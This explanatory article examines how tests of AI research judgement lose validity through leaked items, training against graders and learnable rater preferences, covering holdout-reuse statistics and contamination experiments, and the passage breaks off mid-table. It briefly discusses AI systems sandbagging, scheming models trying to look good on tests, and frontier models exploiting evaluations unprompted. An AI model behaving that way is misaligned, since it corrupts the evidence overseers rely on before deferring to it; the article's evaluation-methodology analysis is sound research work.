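# How tests of AI research judgement lose validity through leaked items, training against graders and learnable rater preferences

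## What tests of research judgement measure, and how their scores can mislead

Research judgement, also called research taste, is the ability to tell which research ideas, plans or arguments are good, before or without decisive evidence. A supervisor uses it when she steers a student away from a dull question, and a funding panel uses it on every application. Researchers have recently begun to build tests of this ability in AI systems, largely because some of them want those systems to take over parts of research, including research on AI safety. Each question in such a test is called an item. The answer key specifies the correct answers, and the grader is the person, model or program that scores a model's answers.

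In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a test from pairs of AI safety proposals, which a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote in reply to short questions. In one sample question, a team has defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. The defences score well on the team's benchmarks, but once the system is in use, attacks that look nothing like the test set get through. The question is what research would help.

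A model might be shown two replies and asked which is better. Proposal A would collect several thousand more attacks and add them to the benchmark. Proposal B would sort the known attacks into families, tune the defence on some families, attack it with the others, and measure how quickly protection falls off as the attacks become less familiar. In TASTE, the answer key comes from an experienced researcher who scored each proposal overall from 1 (about what a typical language model would produce) to 5 (about what a full-time safety researcher would). A pair entered the test only if the two scores differed by at least two points and the researcher reported strong confidence in both. If the researcher gave A a 2 and B a 4, a model that picks B gets the point.

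Nobody has run either study, so nobody knows whether B would have taught the team anything. The model earned the point by agreeing with one person who had read two short plans. That agreement is evidence of research judgement only if the person had good research judgement and the model chose B by weighing the proposals.

### Why deference would rest on such tests

Tests of research judgement matter because developers may defer to AI systems, which means letting them make research and safety decisions that people no longer check in detail. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes full deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Deference can also be partial, with people still doing the work in some domains. Greenblatt thinks that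 deferring in a rush poses huge risks, but that it is probably still the best strategy for a developer who cannot get more time.

The systems would need sound judgement where feedback is poor or absent. He worries, among other things, that an AI might have poor taste in conceptual alignment research (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and so make progress on safety too slowly to keep up with its own growing capabilities. Developers need evidence of good judgement before they defer to the systems, because afterwards they will largely have stopped checking.

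Greenblatt would collect most of the evidence through behavioural testing. Developers could give the AI real work in the domain they want to automate, or set it problems in a field that people know better, such as string theory. They could also use narrower exams and benchmarks, which would include the prompt-injection item. He also suggests having an AI try to reproduce or improve on research that organizations did but never published. Developers would use cheap tests for day-to-day iteration and occasionally check the results with expensive ones. He expects this to yield enough signal to improve a system, but does not claim that it will give high assurance.

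Greenblatt's doubts about scoring matter most here. The tests have to support conclusions about tasks that nobody could have checked, at a scale too large to try even once. Many of the tests would depend on people's judgement of AI outputs, and in philosophy or other conceptual work, more effort does not reliably make that judgement more accurate. Experts could need many months or years to check a project that represents several years of human work. Greenblatt expects the testing to need a lot of human taste and labour, which AI systems cannot easily replace before they are ready for deference. He thinks it would be "a huge mess" if a developer had only a few months.

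Overfitting is a concern throughout Redwood Research's discussion. A developer who keeps adjusting a system until it does well on human-judged tests may end up with a system that approximates human judgement, mistakes included. Greenblatt suggests measuring this danger by selecting training methods under weak oversight, grading the results under better and more expensive oversight, and seeing how far performance drops. He also says it might be reasonable, in the final training run, to train on signals previously used only as tests. He calls this somewhat risky, which seems too mild, because those tests would no longer provide an independent check on the model the developer was about to trust.

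### Which research people can check

Greenblatt treats human judgement as a weak tool that may still be of some use to developers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Reasonable experts can disagree about fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people are good at spotting buses in pictures, even though nobody can fully specify what makes a picture show a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement errs systematically, so that averaging more opinions does not remove the error. One of their examples, deciding which research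 directions deserve resources, is research judgement.

Science has always included such tasks and has mostly managed despite them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. The mistake was tolerable because later work corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, the research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. By scheming, they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate looks good enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to write the assessment of its own successor. Many fuzzy judgements therefore feed into one decision, and people may discover that the estimate was over-optimistic only after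 a dangerous system is in use.

The assessment can fail even when each piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next system is safe and all rest on one assumption about how AI agents work. If each paper has a one-in-five chance of being wrong (an invented figure) and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers are all wrong exactly when the assumption is wrong, the chance is one in five. The same arithmetic applies to ten tests of research judgement whose answer keys all come from like-minded raters.

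Bowkis and colleagues add that AI-written research may hide its errors better than human research does. They attribute this to optimization pressure, meaning any process that changes or selects models according to their score on a test or from a grader. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it, and they grant that many of current models' errors are still fairly easy to catch.

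In April 2025, Carlsmith had already taken a more hopeful position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which divides research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they weigh hypotheses against experimental data or check the mathematics, and they have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. Much alignment research looks to him like normal science, such as training a model on insecure code and finding that it misbehaves in unrelated settings. Such experiments often run at computer speed and give researchers direct access to the thing they study. Carlsmith concludes that developers should be comparatively optimistic about automating this empirical research, and could then use large amounts of it to improve how they evaluate the rest.

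The rest is what he calls conceptual research, where the only available check is to think and argue. It includes threat models, overall strategies, attempts to formalize notions such as agency, and safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to use. The label has nothing to do with how clever the work is. Einstein's relativity falls outside it, because predictions and mathematics could settle the matter. Humanity's record of evaluating conceptual work looks weak to Carlsmith, although he points out that developers need only recognize work at the level of top human experts, which is easier than knowing the truth. (Experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so he also has to ask: top level according to whom?)

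The two positions are closer than they look. Carlsmith accepts that assembling experimental results into a safety case is partly conceptual work, so on his account too, the step that decides deployment remains in the unchecked part. They disagree about how much can happen safely before that step. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a competent automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that work that looks clear-cut involves many small judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds, and those choices affect the experiment's value.

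The prompt-injection item falls on both sides of Carlsmith's line. Anyone with the money can run Proposal B and look at the result, which makes it normal science. But the team has to choose before it spends the money, when it can only think about the proposal. A test maker, unlike the team, can wait for the evidence and then score the model's choice, but whether the maker does so depends on the answer key.

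### Where the answers come from

The answer key closest to the facts is the result of doing the research. *TasteVal* (2026) comes near to this. It compares AI systems' work on research tasks with attempts by human experts who have the same budgets of computing power and time. The 24 experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field before they began. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they all had the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to do the coding. Fixing the coding model is sensible because results would otherwise reflect programming skill as much as the choice of what to try. The human benchmark on each task is the best of at least two attempts, so it still partly reflects luck. The larger limitation is that an outcome key can cover only questions that an experiment can answer within the budget, so it works best in the part of research where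 people need AI judgement least.

A later publication record takes less work to obtain, because it already exists. The test maker selects papers, hides what became of them, and has the model predict which did well. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the speed at which a paper gathers citations, and describes the metric as flawed. Citations follow fashionable topics and famous laboratories as well as good ideas, and a proposal that its author wisely abandoned has no record. Hindsight also gets into the test items. *TastyBench* aimed for summaries free of anything that depended on a paper's results, but researchers write their introductions and methods sections after the results are in, and those sections often discuss them.

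Expert ratings can cover any research question, including conceptual ones that no experiment or record will settle in time. Baig and colleagues use them for this reason, but because experts often disagree, they looked for cases on which researchers agree. Such a test leaves out many of the hard calls. Ratings also reflect any errors the raters share, and the raters are usually few and busy. Baig and colleagues had ten, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Each spent 90 minutes alone on fifteen proposals and then 60 minutes discussing them with a partner, or about ten minutes a proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, made the same calculation and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Ten minutes might be enough for a funding panel, but it is not much for an answer key that is supposed to certify judgement in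 place of human checking.

### How a score loses its meaning

The problems described so far lie in the answer key, and they would remain even if the score accurately measured good judgement as the key defines it. A separate problem arises when the score stops measuring even that. This can happen in three ways, and each can affect the prompt-injection item, whose keyed answer is B.

**Test items can leak into training data.** Suppose a rater posts the question, both proposals and the verdict on a forum, and a developer's web crawl collects the page. The next model trains on it and picks B from memory. This is contamination, the presence of test items, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. Deleting every copy of the page would not rule out contamination. A blogger who has never heard of the test might argue that injection defences should be tested against whole families of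 attack that their designers left out of the tuning. A model that trains on the blog post has been exposed to the answer without seeing the item. This is soft contamination, in which the text matches the item in content but not in wording.

Soft contamination is hard to condemn outright, because a student who read the same post would also have learned something about research. Its seriousness depends on how far the benefit extends. If the model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks, it has generalized only shallowly. It has become better at judging pairs in this format from this generator, but no better at telling a good grant application from a bad one.

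**Developers train against the grader.** Suppose instead that the item hasn't leaked, and the developer turns it into an open task. The model writes its own proposal for the prompt-injection team, and a program fitted to past ratings marks it from 1 to 5. Thousands of rounds of training then reinforce whatever raises the mark. The proposals may improve at first. Later the model learns to include crisp lists of deliverables and confident talk of baselines, which the program marks highly, whether or not the plan makes sense. Overoptimization means raising a grader's score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or falls.

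Developers can optimize against a test through selection as well as training. If a developer tries twenty versions of a model on the same items and ships the highest scorer, part of that version's lead is luck. A proper held-out set contains items that the developer uses neither for training nor for deciding how to train. The second condition is much easier to break without noticing. One way to break it is adaptive reuse, which means letting earlier scores on a set influence what the developer tests on it next.

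**The model learns the raters' taste.** Suppose the researcher who preferred B tends to favor any design that leaves out whole categories of data, and this shows in many of their other ratings. A model that has seen enough of those ratings picks B because it recognizes the habit, and it would pick B just as readily in a case where leaving out categories was a waste of money. It can do this without a leaked copy of the item and without training on the ratings. When Baig and colleagues put sample ratings into the models' prompts, the models often justified their answers by checking which techniques particular researchers preferred. Taste and judgement are hard to distinguish because a good researcher's preferences partly reflect good judgement. But if a model scores well only with the original raters, its score is a poor reason to trust it with anyone else's research.

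These three problems overlap in practice. Leaked ratings make a rater's preferences easier to learn, and a grader fitted to three people's ratings will pass on their preferences. Different checks still help to separate the problems. A score that came from memory should fall when the items are replaced with new ones on unfamiliar subjects. If the score holds up on new items but drops when an independently built grader marks the same answers, overoptimization is the more likely cause. A score that came from learning the raters' preferences can hold up under both checks and drop only when new raters with different preferences supply the answer key.

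Test makers can also try to prevent the damage. A date-split test uses only events or papers from after the model's training cutoff. Test makers keep the items in a private set from the public, and sometimes from developers. They replace the items in a rotating set on a schedule, and retire a one-use set after scoring it once for a single decision.

All three routes tend to raise a score without a matching gain in judgement. A low score may accurately reflect poor judgement, or the test may have given the model too little time or context, which a better set-up can correct. A model may also have better judgement than its score suggests because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith treats sandbagging as a problem of scheming, separate from failures such as sycophancy, where a model plays to its evaluators' biases without any plan to undermine them. Redwood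 Research's post also assumes that developers deal with scheming by other means, and warns that a schemer would probably try to look good on the tests. Deliberate deception can therefore raise or lower a score. The three routes require no intent from the model and can arise from ordinary training and careless handling of the test.

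## Statistical theory of reusing a held-out set

A developer can keep every test item secret, train on none of them, and still get a score that overstates its model's ability. This can happen when the developer makes decisions based on earlier scores, because each decision then depends a little on the particular items in the set. Computer scientists developed the theory of this problem for machine learning in general, then checked it on image recognition and prediction contests. Apart from a few figures from TASTE, everything below comes from those fields.

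### Luck in one score and in the best of twenty

A model that guesses on a test of 92 two-choice items, the size of TASTE, has a one-half chance of getting each item right, so it will score 50% on average. Assuming for now that the items are independent of one another, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. About one guessing model in twenty will score below 40% or above 60%.

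Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all guessing independently, and keeps the highest scorer. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 59.7%. On fresh items it would average 50%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general rule that if developers repeatedly choose the model with the lowest test error, that error will understate the true one, sometimes substantially.

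Luck alone could produce the range of scores on TASTE. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between about 41% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, their scores would on average range from about 40% to 60%, so the range alone is no evidence that any of the models can judge a proposal. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

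Versions of one model give mostly the same answers, so luck moves their scores up or down together, and choosing the best of them raises the score less than it would with independent guessers. If the scores of the 20 guessers had a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the winner would average only 54.9%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is named after this effect, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites it for the finding that models trained on the same benchmark often make highly similar predictions. Shared luck can still make a whole family of models score too high on one set, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it.

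Shared proposals have the opposite effect. Baig and colleagues drew their 92 pairs from only 50 proposals and let one proposal appear in as many as ten pairs. A model that misjudges such a proposal can get up to ten pairs wrong and lose nearly 11 points. The 92 pairs therefore carry less information than 92 independent items. If they were only as informative as 46 independent items (an invented figure), the standard error would be 7.4 points and the best of 20 independent guessers would score about 64% on average.

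### Why adaptive reuse does more damage

Statisticians can easily correct for choosing the best model from a list if the developer settled the list before seeing any scores. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the probability of one model's score on n independent items differing from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With 92 items, the error is at most 14 points with 95% confidence. To cover all the models on a list of 20, the developer multiplies the failure probability by 20, which raises the bound to 19 points at the same confidence. With 1,000 models, it rises only to 24 points.

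Adaptive reuse breaks the condition that the list of models is fixed. Suppose a developer changes a model's instructions, sees the score rise by three points and keeps the change. Part of the rise may be a real improvement, and part may be luck on these 92 items. The developer is more likely to keep changes that got lucky, so each new version starts with some luck from earlier rounds and can add more. Adaptive reuse can therefore combine the luck of many models, while a single choice from a fixed list includes only the luck of the chosen model.

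*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a score on a held-out set when the attacker sees only total scores, never the correct answers. The attacker submits answer sheets filled in at random, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final sheet by majority vote among them. On average, the kept sheets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On 92 items, 100 random sheets would produce a final sheet that scores about 71% on average, while the best single sheet would average about 63%. Neither would do better than chance on new items.

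An analyst can get a similar result in good faith, because checking findings on held-out data looks like good practice. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes per example. They assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that showed the same correlation in the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. When the analyst scored the classifier on the same held-out examples, it appeared to be over 63% accurate.

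### How much damage a given amount of feedback can do

The damage to a test's validity depends on how many bits of information the developer learns from it. A pass/fail answer carries one bit. An exact score on 92 items can take 93 values, so it carries about 6.5 bits. The number of bits can be used to derive an upper limit on the error.

Suppose all the feedback a developer receives before the final test amounts to b bits. There are then at most 2^b possible histories of feedback. The developer's method turns each history into one final model (any random choices can be fixed beforehand), so there are at most 2^b models that the developer could end up with. In principle, someone could write out this list before drawing a single test item. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model on the list, and the probability that at least one of them has an error above ε is at most 2^b × 2 exp(−2nε²).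 The final model must be on the list, whichever one it is. Setting this probability equal to d and solving for ε gives the bound:

error ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n)), with probability at least 1 − d.

Dwork and colleagues prove the general version of the step that multiplies the failure probability by the number of possible outputs. For n = 92 and d = 0.05, the bound is about 14 points when the developer uses the set only once. After ten pass/fail answers it is 24 points, so a model that scores 74% might be guessing. After ten exact scores it is 52 points, which is too wide to be useful, because a score of 75% would show only that the model's true accuracy is at least 23%.

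The bound limits the harm from any possible use of the feedback, including attacks, so ordinary development will usually do much less than the bound allows. With a bound of 52 points, the developer can no longer use the test set's statistics to defend the score and needs some other reason to believe it.

The bit count has to include everything anyone involved has learned about the set. If a developer sees which of the 92 items a model got right, that report carries 92 bits, and the bound rises to 61 points. Reading the items may reveal far more. Published scores of other companies' models also count if they influence what the developer tries next. The bound also assumes that items are independent, so the figures above are too optimistic for a test whose items share proposals.

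Even a perfect statistical guarantee would cover only the model's accuracy on new items from the same source, scored with the same kind of answer key, so it would not rule out that the model had merely learned the raters' preferences.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing a held-out set while revealing little information about it. The developer accesses the held-out set only through Thresholdout, which needs a training set from the same source for comparison.

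The developer submits a question whose answer is an average, such as the share of items that a model gets right. Thresholdout computes this average on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, it returns the training-set figure, and the developer learns only that the held-out figure is close. If the difference is larger, the developer has overfitted to the training set, and Thresholdout returns the held-out figure with some noise added. Each such correction uses one unit of a fixed budget, and Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out.

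The noise ensures that no single held-out item has much effect on any answer, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that a developer who sees only such answers cannot overfit much to the held-out set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the set, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the threshold Dwork and colleagues had chosen. When they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

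A simpler algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, gives only yes/no answers and stops after a set number of failures. Ten pass/fail answers can normally form 1,024 sequences. If the test stops at the first failure, only 11 are possible, and the bound for 92 items falls from 24 points to 18.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard is an easier case, because people mostly want to know which submission is the best so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for this purpose. The organizer chooses a step size, say 3 points, and the Ladder stores the best score it has released. When a new submission beats that score by more than the step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the stored score, so the participant does not find out whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

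This makes the attack with random answer sheets far less effective, since most sheets produce no new information. Scores run from 0 to 100%, so with a step of 3 points the Ladder can announce at most 34 improvements, however many submissions arrive. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories and apply the same argument as in the bits bound. With k submissions and n items, the error of the released best score is at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. They also show that no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee can be this strong because it covers only the best score. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions.

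Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically with a rough significance test. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a prediction competition platform, through this version, the ranking barely changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors, although the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting. The protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to ten teams in one company that each keep their own record of best scores and share what they learn.

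### How large a set each method needs

The table gives the number of independent items, calculated from the constants in these proofs, that guarantees an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence. Testing one model without any earlier feedback requires 185 items.

| Feedback | Items for 10 rounds | Items for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, all models chosen in advance | 300 | 530 |
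| Adaptive, pass/fail answers | 530 | 35,000 |
| Adaptive, exact scores | 4,400 | 670,000 |
| Adaptive, Ladder | 26,000 | 43,000 |
| Adaptive, Thresholdout with a budget of one correction | 1.0 million | 1.7 million |

The proven requirements for the Ladder and Thresholdout are smaller than those for exact scores only when there are many rounds. Between 10 and 1,000 rounds, the number of items required for exact scores grows about 150-fold, while the numbers for the Ladder and Thresholdout less than double. At ten rounds, both require more items than exact scores do. This reflects slack in the proofs, since the Ladder reveals no information that exact scores would not. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough in their experiment, so the required sizes may be much larger than necessary. Even so, a test maker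 with 92 items cannot rely on either guarantee. With that many items and ten submissions, the Ladder's theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 67 points.

### When a test reports several scores

The theory is less reassuring for tests that report more than one number. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that the Ladder works because records, each of which releases information, are rare. If a test scores proposals separately for importance and feasibility, there are many ways to weight the two scores, and a model has more chances to set a record because it can win under one weighting while losing under the others.

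They prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the required set size still grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But the size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number reaches some constant multiple of log k, the size has to grow with √k, as it does when the set is used to answer every adaptive question. The natural logarithm of a thousand submissions is about seven, and many rubrics have seven criteria, although the unknown constant makes this only a rough comparison.

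Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. They submitted random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined these rules by majority vote into a final rule. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's results on each task only if no earlier submission dominated it across the tasks. The final rule then ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials.

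The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. People rarely try thousands of variants by hand, but automated searches can. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a search run by a language model as the adaptive analyst in this theory. In its programming tests, frontier models exploited the evaluation without being asked to.

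### Evidence that reuse did less harm than the theory allows

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both, using images from the original sources and the original labelling instructions. They tested models from across that period on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

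The pattern across models does not fit the damage that the theory predicts. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also ranked in almost the same order on both sets. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were probably slightly harder. They do not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points, which their method could not detect.

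Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because they split each test set at random into two parts, so neither should be harder than the other. The public part supplies scores during the contest, and the private part decides the winner at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little or no adaptive overfitting in most contests. The effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy among the best submissions.

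These results changed how many researchers think about reuse. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by them. Later work on automated tuning found similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of searches over training settings. In the rest, it was usually mild but sometimes severe, according to the summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

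The small effect has several plausible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are running the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods produce a limited range of models, so few may be able to exploit the quirks of a test set. Their data do not favour one explanation over the other. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* takes up Arora and Zhang's idea for making the second explanation measurable, which is to count the bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A short description leaves little room for information about particular items. This is the same count as in the bits bound, applied to the model instead of the feedback.

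### Whether small expert-rated sets enjoy the same protection

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from large sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues that there is little cause for concern when researchers evaluate many finished models at once, because machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items. Roelofs and colleagues give the public set size for 32 Kaggle contests scored by accuracy. The median is 3,000 items, and only two sets have fewer than 92. Some of the contests with unusually large gaps between public and private scores had very small test sets, including one with 400 public items and one with 209. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because small sets also produce large gaps by chance.

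The unconscious Ladder would also be hard to follow on a small set. Near 50%, the difference between two models that answer independently has a standard error of 7.4 points on 92 items, so a lead must be about 15 points to be convincing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with their answer key 77% of the time, which leaves room for only one such lead between guessing and that level. Similar models need a smaller lead because they disagree on fewer items. But a developer who wants to make progress will still be tempted to act on differences of three or four points, which are mostly noise.

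*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that reusing a held-out set does less harm when each item has many possible answers. A test of paired proposals also lacks this possible protection, because each item has only two answers, compared with a thousand in ImageNet. The number of answers can't be decisive, since many Kaggle contests with two-way questions showed little overfitting, but those contests usually had thousands of questions.

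The theory holds for any answer key, including one made of opinions, but subjective labels make it much harder to tell whether reuse has damaged a test. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet sets from the same pool of images, all correctly labelled, and varied only how strongly the human labellers had to agree before an image was included. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the sets. If labeller agreement matters this much for recognizing everyday objects, a new set of research proposals with new raters could easily produce a large drop in scores unrelated to reuse.

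A random split, as on Kaggle, would avoid that problem, but 92 items are too few to split. With 46 items in each half, the difference between a guessing model's two scores has a standard error of more than 10 points. Reuse would have to inflate the score on one half by about 20 points before anyone could confidently detect it.

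## Controlled experiments on training with leaked or equivalent items

When a test maker randomly splits a test into public and private halves, the halves contain similar kinds of items as well as being equally difficult. A model that trains on material resembling the public half may therefore improve on the private half too, even if no private items have leaked. Researchers can measure this effect by adding test items, or equivalents of them, to a model's training data and comparing the result with a model trained without them. The main experiments of this kind use programming problems, logic puzzles, mathematics and forecasting questions, so any conclusions about research judgement have to be extrapolated from those tasks.

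### Exact copies

The effect of training on word-for-word copies of benchmark items depends heavily on the number of copies. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed two language models trained on the same text, except that one also saw benchmark items. One copy of an item raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40 points.

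Later training can erase the score gain from leaked items. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), models trained on five copies of a mathematics test early in training briefly scored higher than models trained without it, then fell back to the same level. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) could bring the gap back. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found forgetting, but items repeated 144 times still had a measurable effect after much more training. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and adding fresh training data reduced the gain.

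The effect of leaked copies has less time to fade when they appear during fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, averaged 42% on six benchmarks after clean fine-tuning and 53% when the fine-tuning data included three copies of each benchmark.

### Searching a training corpus for equivalents

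Developers usually try to delete exact copies of test items before training, but text that matches an item only in content is much harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such text, which they call semantic duplicates, in the training data of the language model Olmo 3. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes this data. The researchers searched all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the data from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training.

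They first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared these lists to find the training texts closest to each test item, then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each match was a duplicate. A match counted as a duplicate if the two problems were the same, or if solving the training problem would also solve the test problem.

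The researchers checked this judge against about 200 pairs they had labelled by hand. It mostly erred by missing duplicates. On CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, it rejected about 30% of the pairs in which the training problem covered the test problem.

They found duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces items and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners. The MBPP figure may be inflated, because the judge also accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs there. At that rate, almost any item could get a false duplicate among a hundred candidate matches. But for 90% of MBPP items, they found a duplicate when checking only the closest text in each part of the training data, and the judge's errors are too rare to explain that.

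In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the duplicate is a different problem that the same algorithm solves, rather than a rewording. In one MBPP item, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its duplicate in the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second.

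For 76% of the test items, Olmo 3 therefore had a chance to learn the solution from another text, though it had not necessarily seen the items themselves. A correct answer on one of these items is weaker evidence that the model could have worked out the solution.

### Why text matching misses them

Most published decontamination methods compare strings of text. A typical one deletes a training text if it shares a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the methods that developers disclose and found run lengths from 10 to 20. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check on meaning, without giving details. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published methods to the duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5%.

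The two problems in the binary-string example share an algorithm but no long run of words, and a filter that matched on much shorter runs would delete large amounts of uncontaminated text. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that tolerates changes of wording and lists contaminated benchmark items that exact matching had missed.

Exact copies get through as well. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for Olmo 3's last training stage contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they think the copies are the likely reason. This is plausible but unproven, because the previous stage had raised the score by 10 points without any duplicates. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in some other public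 base models, which write out complete test items that appear nowhere in their input.

### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in two and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a control, a different benchmark that tests a similar skill. Shallow generalization would raise scores on both halves but not on the control.

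They wrote the semantic duplicates with help from language models. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the solver chooses between two suspects, they kept the logic of each case and generated a new story around it. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they rephrased the tasks and produced new Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for the model to imitate.

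The table gives accuracy in per cent, with one typical version of the semantic duplicates for MuSR and ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark (control) | Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
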